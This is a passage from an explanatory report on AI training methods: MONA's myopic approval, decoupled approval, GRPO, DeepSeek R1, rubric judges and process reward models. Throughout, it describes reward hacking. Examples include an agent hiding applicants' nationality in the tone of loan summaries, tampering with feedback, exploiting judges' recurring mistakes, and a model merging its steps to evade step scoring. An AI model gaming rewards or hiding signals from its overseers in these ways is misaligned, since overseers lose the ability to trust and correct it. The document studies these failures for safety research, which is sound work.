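A TIPS judge doesn't need an answer key or rollouts to score a new solution, so it resembles an overseer more than Math-Shepherd's procedure does. But it sees the whole solution, including what came after each step, so its scores aren't forecasts. Its training also teaches it to predict whatever the original check accepted, so a judge trained on a faulty check could learn to approve steps that help a model exploit the fault.

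### How outcomes defeat a short horizon

In the test-writing example, myopic optimisation favoured thorough tests when an overseer read them, but easy tests when their score was the later program's pass rate. The table adds three more ways to score the first step, again with invented numbers and a one-step horizon.

| How the tests get their score | Easy tests | Thorough tests | Training favours |
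|---|---|---|---|
| An overseer reads them | 0.6 | 0.8 | Thorough |
| Average pass rate of later programs | 1.0 | 0.7 | Easy |
| Progress, starting from an expected pass rate of 0.85 | +0.15 | −0.15 | Easy |
| Overseer's score plus average pass rate | 1.6 | 1.5 | Easy |
| Average pass rate on good hidden tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | Thorough |

Progress scoring doesn't help, since subtracting the same starting value from both pass rates leaves the gap between them unchanged. Adding the overseer's score to the pass rate gives 1.6 and 1.5, the same totals as ordinary undiscounted reinforcement learning, because the approval now includes the later reward.

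Rollouts give the right result in the last row because the model can't influence the hidden tests. It can't influence Math-Shepherd's answer key either. The technique becomes dangerous when developers apply it to tasks where an earlier step can affect how the later check works.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on observing what an action led to. They cite Math-Shepherd as one of the methods that this rules out. They also describe six ways of constructing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

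| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and whether the action would help | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | The overseer must be able to see why the action helps |
| A more capable predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the forecast | May foresee a high reward without reporting that the agent will get it by cheating |
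| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards nearly everything that ordinary training would, except exploits that the simulator doesn't reproduce |
| The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer calculates the approval as ordinary training would | Identical to ordinary reinforcement learning |

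Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. It is less restrictive than the first because judging a plan is easier than inventing it and carrying it out.

The third option shows that an accurate forecast can still be a bad source of approval. In the loan task, the model summarises an application and then decides from the summary alone. The designers don't want it to use the applicant's nationality. Traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary contains a hidden clue to nationality. They would correctly bet on a high reward, since the clue makes the decision more accurate. The overseer would see only the price and approve. A judge trained on past outcomes could fail in the same way, because it too learns to predict success regardless of how the agent achieves it.

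The loan task also directly tested approval based on rollouts. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training didn't change, and let it make the decision. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. Training had a one-step horizon, and the agent could not coordinate with a later version of itself.

The reward hacking came back anyway, as the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary and the frozen model reacted to the tone. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the decisions. The researchers had seen similar shifts in tone under ordinary training. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when she was listed as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when she was listed as English.

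Freezing the second model stops the two steps from developing a shared code, but training can still fit the first step's output to what the frozen model responds to. This experiment corresponds most closely to the fourth option, with the frozen model in place of the overseer. It shows that a one-step horizon is not enough to prevent multi-step reward hacking, but it covers only one two-step task, so it doesn't show how often rollout-based approval would cause problems on other tasks.

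### Decoupled approval

A one-step horizon also doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the feedback on its current action. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues addressed this problem in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), two years before Uesato's study of arithmetic. Their co-author Richard Ngo also published his arguments against short-horizon training in 2020.

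Their agent chooses two actions at each step, independently and with the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, called the query. The agent learns only from the feedback on the query. If the action it carries out corrupts that feedback, the corruption therefore affects the score of the query, which was chosen independently.

Suppose an agent can either work, which the overseer scores at 1, or press a button, which the overseer scores at 0. Pressing the button also adds 10 to any feedback that arrives. The agent chooses each action half the time.

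| Training | Average feedback for working | Average feedback for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: feedback on the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled: feedback on the query | 1 + 5 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In standard training, pressing the button looks far better than working, even though the horizon is one step. In decoupled training, the agent presses the button half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so the average feedback on either action rises by 5. Working keeps its true advantage of 1, and the agent learns to work even if the overseer doesn't know that the button exists.

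Uesato and colleagues proved that, on average, training then changes the agent just as it would with uncorrupted feedback. In a simulated 3D environment designed to study tampering, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. The overseer in these experiments was an accurate synthetic approval signal.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every query. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't fit this assumption. If an agent persuaded its overseer that pressing buttons was admirable, that would raise the score for pressing but not for working. Decoupling would offer no protection, because the corruption would raise the score of the action that caused it.

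Farquhar and colleagues see a conceptual link between decoupled approval and scoring an action with a frozen model's rollouts, since both separate the feedback from what the trained agent goes on to do. But in decoupled approval the overseer judges a proposed action without having anyone carry it out. This is close to Christiano's definition of an action's rating as what the overseer would say if asked about the action instead of seeing it done. Rollouts, by contrast, make the score depend on the action's consequences. Decoupling protects the feedback on the present action from some kinds of corruption, while MONA removes the incentive to prepare for rewards at later steps.

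### A learned overseer in the gridworld

Farquhar and colleagues left open which kinds of approval best balance safety and usefulness. Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, began testing this in March 2026. His paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, uses the gridworld in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and push in two.

Heath first confirmed the original contrast using the data that MONA's designers had released. He then replaced their ideal approval with a learned overseer made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action came from a run with the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it came from a run with reward hacking. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

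| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer (Heath's run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and he ran most configurations only once. The agent usually failed at the task altogether and, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have taught it to behave as intended or to block the camera.

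The learned overseer also had an advantage that a real one might lack, because training the second classifier requires someone to identify which runs contain reward hacking. MONA is meant to prevent exploits that the overseer can't recognise, so a harder test would be to train the overseer on examples that don't reveal the exploit, and then train the agent for long enough to find it.

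## Outcome rewards and the training of reasoning models

A developer that can reliably check a model's final result can reward that result directly, without labeling each step. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained R1 this way, and researchers still build on the algorithm it used.

### One round of training

DeepSeek introduced the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In each round, the model writes several answers to the same problem. With a verifiable reward, a program then gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how well the answer did compared with the rest of its group:

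advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43.

| | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two correct answers | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Each of the six wrong answers | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

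Training makes every token of the correct answers more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Rarer results have a larger effect. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, but if seven were correct, each would get 0.38. To keep the model from changing too abruptly, GRPO limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and it penalises the model for drifting from a reference version of itself.

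An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually trains a second model of similar size to predict the eventual reward from each point in an answer. DeepSeek later argued that this prediction is especially hard with a long chain of thought, because the model may still revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO avoids the prediction by comparing finished answers. An overseer who had to approve each line of reasoning before seeing the rest would face much the same difficulty.

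The disadvantage is that GRPO gives every part of an answer the same credit. In the example, a false statement in a correct answer gets the same 1.73 as the step that solved the problem, and a clever idea in a failed answer gets −0.58. These errors partly cancel out over many groups. An opening then becomes more or less likely depending on how often it leads to correct answers, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

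GRPO also learns nothing from the reward when all the answers in a group get the same score, since none is better than average. If each answer has probability p of being correct, *VeriGate* gives the chance of this for a group of G answers as

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model samples eight answers to a problem, the chance that all eight are wrong is 10% when it solves the problem a quarter of the time, but 85% when it solves it 2% of the time. In the *VeriGate* experiments, a model with 1.5 billion weights failed every attempt at 45.6% of its training problems from the MATH dataset. After one pass of GRPO through the data, it still failed every attempt at 39.9%.

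### o1 and R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*. It had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and found that accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time to think before answering. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

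OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement what it had rewarded. The following week CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the company had published little explicit information about the training. Outsiders could see that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, but they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had used step scores in training, as its earlier research on process supervision suggested it might have.

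DeepSeek was much more open about its models in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions, because human reasoning patterns might limit what it discovered. The reward gave equal weight to correctness, meaning a right answer or a program that passed its tests, and to following the required format. DeepSeek did not score the content of the reasoning.

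During training, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each question, at first up to 32,768 tokens long and later up to 65,536. Over 10,400 updates, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with majority voting. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. DeepSeek did not reward these behaviors directly, so they presumably became more common because they made correct answers more likely.

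DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the model may have already seen such reasoning. To test this, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small open model released the month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's, but outcome rewards can evidently improve reasoning without o1's reasoning to copy.

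It is less clear how much of the improvement is new ability. In the earlier *DeepSeekMath* experiments, reinforcement learning made majority votes more accurate but did not increase the share of problems the model solved at least once in many attempts. The researchers concluded that training had mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. That result came from a smaller model and shorter answers, so it may not apply to R1-Zero.

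R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with several thousand readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with further training on examples, and used learned reward models for requests without a checkable answer.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
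|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, percentile among human entrants) | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, win rate) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

Outcome rewards alone had already raised the mathematics score. The extra stages hardly changed it, but they made R1 far better at general requests. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run.

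DeepSeek applied the helpfulness reward model only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It applied the safety reward model to both the reasoning and the summary. It used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

### Why DeepSeek abandoned process reward models

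DeepSeek tried process reward models early in R1's development and gave three reasons for dropping them. General reasoning is hard to divide into small, well-defined steps. It is also hard to check whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, DeepSeek wrote that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computing power and complicates training.

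DeepSeek's earlier work gives some support to the second reason. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong labels in PRM800K, OpenAI's carefully annotated dataset, at about 20%. But the same paper also reports that step scores produced better results than scores for whole answers when DeepSeek trained a model with 1.3 billion weights using GRPO.

These findings are compatible because the two projects compared different things. In the 2024 project, both step scores and outcome scores came from learned reward models. For R1, the alternative to a learned step scorer was an answer key or a set of tests, which is much harder to fool. DeepSeek also chose not to use learned *outcome* reward models for R1's reasoning tasks, again because of reward hacking. Part of the case against scoring steps therefore applies to any learned judge, including a learned model of an overseer's approval.

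*A Survey of Process Reward Models* rates outcome reward models as the most resistant to hacking because they rely on verified answers. That description fits a direct check against an answer key better than it fits a model trained to predict the result of that check.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for choosing among finished answers and for guiding a search, but thought their benefits in large-scale training were too small to justify the extra computation. It didn't claim that this refuted process supervision. It published no figures to support its judgement, so other developers can't tell how close the decision was.

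### Rubrics and model judges

An answer key works only for questions with a definite answer. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's training because they were difficult to check, and it regarded tasks such as writing as an open problem for reinforcement learning. Researchers have since extended outcome rewards to such tasks by having a language model grade each response against a rubric, or list of criteria.

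*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) applies this to agents that search for information and write research reports. A judge model decides how well the report meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted average:

rubric reward = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

In an invented example, a report on a drug should compare it with the alternatives (weight 3), give a source for the dose (weight 2) and define technical terms (weight 1). A report that makes the comparison and defines its terms but gives no source for the dose scores (3 + 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. The researchers add smaller rewards for format, citations and use of the search tool, then train on the total with GRPO, as they would if it came from an answer key.

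*Open Rubric System* (2026) describes other versions, in which the model marks its own work or a judge compares two responses instead of marking each separately. All of them depend on judging a response being easier than writing one, a difference that *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calls the generation-verification gap. Christiano's approval-directed agents depend on a similar assumption.

Some developers publish these rewards in detail. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and for some of the data, a program also checks whether the prediction is right. The developers combine the judge's rewards and the program's rewards in a ratio of 9 to 1, and rely on the program to limit reward hacking. *AgentOmnia* (2026) also uses both a judge and program checks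 for long agent tasks, but converts every result to 0 or 1.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), citing 2026 work from Microsoft and Xiaomi, notes that developers may want to reward style, consistency or length as well as correctness. Each company still decides how much to tell the public about such choices. DeepSeek's account of R1 went through peer review at *Nature*, and Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, urging other firms to do the same.

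A judge's mistakes matter more when training compares answers within a group. Suppose a report deserves 0.65 and the group average is 0.60. If the judge gives it 0.55, its advantage becomes negative, and training discourages a report it should have encouraged. *AgentOmnia* lists such sign changes among the errors that ordinary measures of a judge's accuracy can hide.

Random mistakes in the reward may do limited harm. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards, though it acknowledges that with rubrics the result depends strongly on the quality of the judge. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous, as they are with approval. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with one judge, then had a panel of three leading models from different families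 assess the results.

With weak judges, the training reward rose sharply, but the panel saw no matching improvement. The models increasingly exploited a few of the judges' recurring mistakes, such as giving full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, or counting something as stated when the response only implied it. Stronger judges greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

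A better judge can't correct a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even strong judges using the rubric preferred some responses that judges without it considered worse overall. The trained models' responses became more complete and mentioned more of the rubric's items, but they became less accurate, concise and relevant. In the drug example, adding more comparisons would earn marks even if some of them were wrong, unless the rubric also penalised errors.

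Rubric rewards bring back part of approval-directed training. A judge rates a medical answer by reading it, without waiting to see whether a patient recovers. But the judge rates the finished response, or an agent's whole run, so the credit for early steps still depends on how the whole response or run turned out. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions with correct answers. Such rubrics examine the reasoning, but if the marks are combined into a single score, GRPO still gives the bad step the same credit as the good ones.

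### Step scores as a supplement

By 2026, researchers were again using step scores in training, now often alongside a check of the final answer. *VeriGate* uses step scores only when that check provides no training signal. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it applies ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are wrong, a process reward model scores their steps. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores, compared with the group average.

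The researchers trained Qwen models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. These are the averages for the model with 1.5 billion weights:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only, standard GRPO | 24.8% |
| Final answers only, Dr.GRPO (a corrected version of GRPO) | 26.6% |
| Step scores only, multiplied into one reward per answer | 10.0% |
| Step scores only, with later scores summed | 21.7% |
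| Final answers, with step scores multiplied together when all answers fail | 26.7% |
| Final answers, with each step's own score when all answers fail | 25.3% |
| Final answers, with later step scores summed when all answers fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

VeriGate did best, but by less than the reported averages suggest. The researchers report average improvements of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion weights, but they averaged relative gains, so a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on one test counts as 84%. In percentage points, the average gains over standard GRPO are 3.0 and 1.6, and VeriGate's lead over Dr.GRPO on the smaller model is only 1.2. The larger model's rise from 6.67% to 10% on the AIME is one more correct answer out of 30.

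The table gives stronger evidence for giving answer correctness priority over step scores. Both versions that relied on step scores alone did worse than standard GRPO. The version that multiplied the step scores together also overfit to the process reward model used in training. Its answers averaged 0.51 with that model but only 0.03 with an independent one, while VeriGate's averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both trained models answered correctly less than 2% of the time in that comparison.

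VeriGate credits each step with the sum of later scores, the rule that made training collapse for Cheng and colleagues. Its developers proved that some kinds of inflated reward have no effect, such as adding the same amount to every step's summed credit. The proof does not cover a model that learns to raise every individual step score by the same amount, which would increase the credit of early steps more because more scores follow them. The main protection is probably that VeriGate uses these scores only when all the answers fail.

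Mixing the two kinds of reward on every problem is riskier. Cheng and colleagues stabilised their training by adding verifiable rewards, but training collapsed at update 365 when they doubled the weight of the step scores.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, reported a more favourable result for step scores. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on school arithmetic and calculated the step reward by comparing the model's intermediate results with those in a reference solution, rather than using a learned scorer. The reward was the share of correct steps, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

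| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Accuracy | Solutions with valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | not reported |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding only the steps led to ten percentage points more correct answers than rewarding only the final result. The step reward was based on more information, since it used a full reference solution instead of a single number. The researchers suspect that the dip at a weight of 0.1 comes from conflicting signals, but ordinary variation between training runs could also explain it.

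They also conclude that step rewards improved the reasoning, but their measurements contradict this. The model trained only on steps had the lowest share of valid solutions, matched the reference steps less often than the outcome-trained model, and strayed further from the reference length. The model trained on step rewards mixed with a little outcome reward did best on all three measures. With only 45 questions, these differences are uncertain, but they give no reason to think that rewarding steps alone improved the reasoning.

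*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) addresses the difficulty of obtaining step scores by training a scorer with neither human step labels nor verified answers. It finds the scorer competitive with those trained on expert labels, including as a reward for reinforcement learning. If this holds up on other tasks, it would weaken DeepSeek's objection about the cost of labels, but it would not remove the objection about reward hacking. Unlike rollout methods, this approach would also avoid building outcomes into the scores.

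*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics shaped by subject experts to give agents more frequent feedback on tasks with no exact check. More frequent feedback doesn't by itself shorten the optimisation horizon.

### How far back the credit reaches

Of the methods tested on mathematics, only one applies a one-step horizon to the steps of a solution, and only some of the time.

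| Method | What an early step gets credit for | Myopic within the response? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with an answer key | The final answer | No |
| GRPO with a rubric | The judge's score for the whole response | No |
| Process supervision in *DeepSeekMath* | Its own score and all later step scores | No |
| *VeriGate* | The final answer, or its own and all later step scores if every answer fails | No |
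| *VeriGate* without the summing | The final answer, or only its own score if every answer fails | Only if every answer fails |
| Step rewards used by Palandye and colleagues | The share of correct steps in the whole response | No |

Comparing *VeriGate* with and without the summing of later step scores gives a rough estimate of how much a short horizon lowers accuracy, since the method is otherwise the same. Average accuracy was 25.3% without later scores and 27.8% with them. Far-sighted approval might close some of this gap, because the step scores came from a process reward model that judges steps in mathematics rather than from an overseer asked how useful each step would be.

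All these methods could still count as myopic under Farquhar and colleagues' definition of a step. That definition treats a 30,000-token solution to a mathematics problem as a single action, because no reward or response arrives until the end. There are no later turns whose rewards could count towards that action, so GRPO on such problems already has a one-step horizon across turns.

This doesn't limit the horizon *within* the response. If the model in the test-writing example wrote its tests and its program in one response and were rewarded for the total, GRPO would favour the easy tests, with a total reward of 1.6 against 1.5. The exploit would then fit inside a single action, where MONA offers no protection.

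Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. The model must also be unable to change the boundaries between steps. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a flaw in the calculation penalised answers with more steps, and the model learned to write its whole answer as one step, which defeated the purpose of scoring steps separately. Tool responses are safer boundaries because they come from outside the model.

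Agents do have such boundaries, but outcome training doesn't use them. If a coding agent works for 64 turns and gets a reward when the tests pass, GRPO credits the first action for a result 63 turns later.

GRPO does not require this. A developer could have the agent propose several actions at a given turn, ask an overseer to score each one before the agent acts, and compare only those scores. That would amount to MONA across turns, but the agent would have to generate a new group of proposals at every turn, and the overseer would have to judge each one.

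## What step-by-step approval costs, and where it could pay

An overseer has to judge every step to train an agent with a one-step horizon, whereas an outcome reward needs one check at the end. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on designing trustworthy AI systems, gives the example of an assistant that answers regulatory questions in 12 steps of legal reasoning. Process supervision needs 12 labels per question, from a legal expert or a process reward model, while outcome supervision needs only the final verdict. The difference in effort is probably smaller than 12 to 1 if there is no answer key, because an expert who checks the verdict has to work through much of the reasoning anyway. If there is an answer key or a set of tests, judging each step adds substantial work.

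### Counting the judgements

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on 10,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each task and 64 turns per attempt. The 64 turns match the software-repair set-up described earlier, and the other numbers are invented.

| Feedback | Judgements or checks needed |
|---|---|
| One automatic check per attempt | 80,000 |
| One judgement for every 16 turns | 320,000 |
| One judgement per turn | 5,120,000 |

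The last figure is the same if the agent attempts each task once but proposes eight actions at every turn for the overseer to compare. At two minutes per judgement, people would need about 171,000 hours, or 95 years of full-time work. If they scored one action in a hundred and a model learned to score the rest, they would need about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. The agent would then learn from a model that imitates the overseer and makes some errors. DeepSeek gave the cost of human labels as one reason for dropping step scorers from R1's training.

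The developer also has to pay for the runs themselves. Suppose a run costs $1 in computing and an automatic check costs one cent. Approval training is then cheaper overall only if it reaches the same performance in fewer runs:

| Cost of one judgement | Cost of a run with 64 judgements | Approval is cheaper if it needs fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| $0.005 (a short AI judgement) | $1.32 | 77% as many runs |
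| $0.05 (a longer AI judgement) | $4.20 | 24% as many runs |
| $1 (a person) | $65.00 | 1.6% as many runs |

In mathematics, Setlur and colleagues needed about a sixth as much data when they added progress scores to outcome rewards, a saving large enough to pay for the five-cent judgements. Cheng and colleagues needed about 30% as many updates with step scores, which would pay for only the cheapest judgements. But neither experiment used a one-step horizon, and Setlur's scores came from rollouts. The results show that frequent feedback can save a lot of training, but not how much an overseer's forecasts would save.

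### How much a final result can teach

The possible saving depends on how much a model can learn from final results alone. Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about this.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, considered a set of recorded runs in which only the total reward is known. Their method looks for a step-reward function whose sums come closest to the recorded totals, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. They proved that, with high probability, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most a constant times

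H^(3/2) × √(C × log(R/δ) ÷ n)

Here H is the number of steps in a run, n is the number of runs, R is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given action in a given situation and how often the recorded runs contain it. If C stays the same, doubling the length of the runs requires eight times as much data for the same guarantee.

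Jia and colleagues showed that data covering the individual actions is enough. Many researchers had expected outcome feedback to do much worse, because they thought the data would have to cover complete runs. Suppose a run has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, the recorded policy chose at random, and a situation is just the step number. At each step, each action appears in half the recorded runs, so C is at most 2, but any particular sequence of 20 actions appears only about once in a million runs.

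This helps less with a language model, whose situation normally includes all the text so far. Two runs that differ in one early word never reach the same situation afterwards, so covering the late situations is as hard as covering complete runs. The theorem also assumes that the total reward is a sum of step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that one fixed policy produced all the runs.

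In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic result for a different kind of process, such as a production line or a chain of reasoning. At each stage, the process is in one of several abstract states, such as "valid so far" or "contains an error", and the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each stage blurs the difference between good and bad earlier steps, because both can lead to similar continuations. If a fraction η of the signal survives each stage, only ηᵏ survives k stages. Beyond a certain distance, the critical horizon, the number of runs needed to judge a step grows exponentially.

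In Emadi's example, a factory makes semiconductors in 50 stages and tests 10,000 finished wafers. With η = 0.85 and a signal strength of 0.2, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. With η = 0.90, it is 72 stages, and testing the finished wafers is enough. Both figures follow from this formula:

critical horizon ≈ log(number of runs × signal strength) ÷ log(1/η)

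By the same formula, with η = 0.85, judging a step takes about 165,000 runs if it comes 64 stages before the result, and more than five billion runs if it comes 128 stages before.

Sampling many attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does, helps only to a limited extent. If the results of any two attempts have correlation ρ, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent attempts. With a correlation of 0.1, even a thousand attempts are equivalent to no more than ten independent ones.

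| | Jia and colleagues | Emadi |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner has to work out | The total reward a new policy would earn | Whether a particular early step was good |
| Main assumption | The recorded runs cover the new policy's actions well | Every stage blurs the difference between good and bad earlier steps |
| Extra data needed when runs double from 64 to 128 steps | 8 times as much, if coverage stays the same | About 33,000 times as much, if η = 0.85 |

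The two results are compatible. Emadi explains that in his setting the coverage ratio grows exponentially with the length of the run, so the other paper's bound guarantees little. The papers also address different questions. A learned reward function can give the right totals while getting the individual steps wrong. For example, it might give an opening move 0.1 too much and whatever follows 0.1 too little. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two, so the errors cancel, but myopic training uses only the first number and may favor the wrong move. Step rewards recovered from totals are therefore a poor substitute for approval, even without reward hacking.

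R1-Zero learned from final answers to write solutions tens of thousands of tokens long, so any blurring on those problems was too weak to prevent learning. But a model can improve a great deal by learning better habits near the end of a solution, so this doesn't show that training credited the early steps accurately. Emadi tested his predictions on simulated processes and on school arithmetic, where solutions are short. He also cites earlier research in which models trained to predict outcomes gave nearly the same prediction for every early step. According to his theory, this was the best they could do with so little information.

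Both papers assume that the step labels are correct, but an overseer's forecast can be wrong. Neither result covers a model that influences how its own steps are checked. The results help estimate the resources that learning requires, but are much less useful for predicting what a model might learn to exploit.

### Where to cut a chain of thought

A developer can reduce the number of judgements by making each step longer. An agent's tool calls provide natural boundaries between steps, but a long chain of thought has none. A 30,000-token chain needs 1,000 judgements if each step is 30 tokens long, but only ten if each step is 3,000.

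Emadi worked out where to put a limited number of checkpoints to make the hardest step as easy to judge as possible. If every step weakens the signal at the same rate, the checkpoints should be evenly spaced. If the rates differ, each checkpoint should go as far along the chain as the amount of data allows, which places more of them where the signal weakens fastest. The number of checkpoints needed grows almost in proportion to the length of the chain.

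These rules are about learning efficiently, but shorter intervals also leave less room for an exploit within a single step. Lindner told Filan that bad outcomes should be easier to avoid if developers can make the steps smaller and still get good performance.

However, short passages can be harder to judge than long ones. Emadi notes that a proof step may look irregular and still be valid in context, and that some components can be tested only after assembly. A reasoning model may also try an approach, abandon it and return to it later. An overseer can tell whether the model is making progress after seeing 3,000 tokens of this, but 30 tokens provide little evidence.

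Small errors matter more in tasks where every step must be correct. If each step of a 100-step proof has a 99% chance of being correct, the whole proof has only a 37% chance, even though the average step score would be high. Errors matter less in many computer tasks, because an agent that opens the wrong page can go back.

### Moves that an overseer wouldn't recognise

Making judgements easier to obtain would not help when an overseer fails to recognise a good action. The MONA paper illustrates this with move 37, AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol. Lindner told Filan that, in a sense, MONA would have prevented AlphaGo from playing it.

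Filan, who follows computer Go, thought AlphaGo's move was not such a bad case for MONA. Lee thought hard about the move instead of dismissing it, and the commentators found it unusual but seemed to start understanding it. Filan guessed that a 5-dan amateur, a strong player well below professional level, would not have rated the move highly, though a top professional of the time might have. He thought some opening moves were better examples of what approval could lose. AI programs overturned parts of accepted opening theory with moves that look bad until a player looks about ten moves ahead.

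The agent can therefore learn a good move that the overseer wouldn't have thought of, as long as the agent tries it and the overseer rates it above the alternatives, perhaps after more thought or an explanation. Lindner suggested that a team of experts could debate an unusual move before rating it. He accepted that the agent would never learn some exceptionally good moves, but thought it might still become significantly superhuman, because people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing them.

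Filan proposed an experiment to find out. A developer would train a Go program using approval from another program that plays like a 5-dan amateur, then measure how far the trained program surpasses its overseer. Lindner called this a great proposal and pointed out that open-source versions of AlphaGo had made such training easier. Go would be a good test because the program's strength is easy to measure, although the rules make it simpler than most work people want agents to do.

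In another of Filan's examples, an agent proposes a strange business plan that a simulator predicts will do very well, but a sceptical overseer rejects it and the agent performs worse. If the overseer trusted the simulator instead, approval would depend partly on the predicted outcome, and would also reward any reward hacking that produced it. Lindner hoped MONA could produce systems capable enough to provide many of the same benefits as outcome training, such as automating alignment research, with much less risk. He did not claim that it could match outcome training when the reward is well specified.

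A reliable check can be extremely valuable when the result is too long or unfamiliar for anyone to foresee. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A person reading one line a second without a break would need more than six months. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

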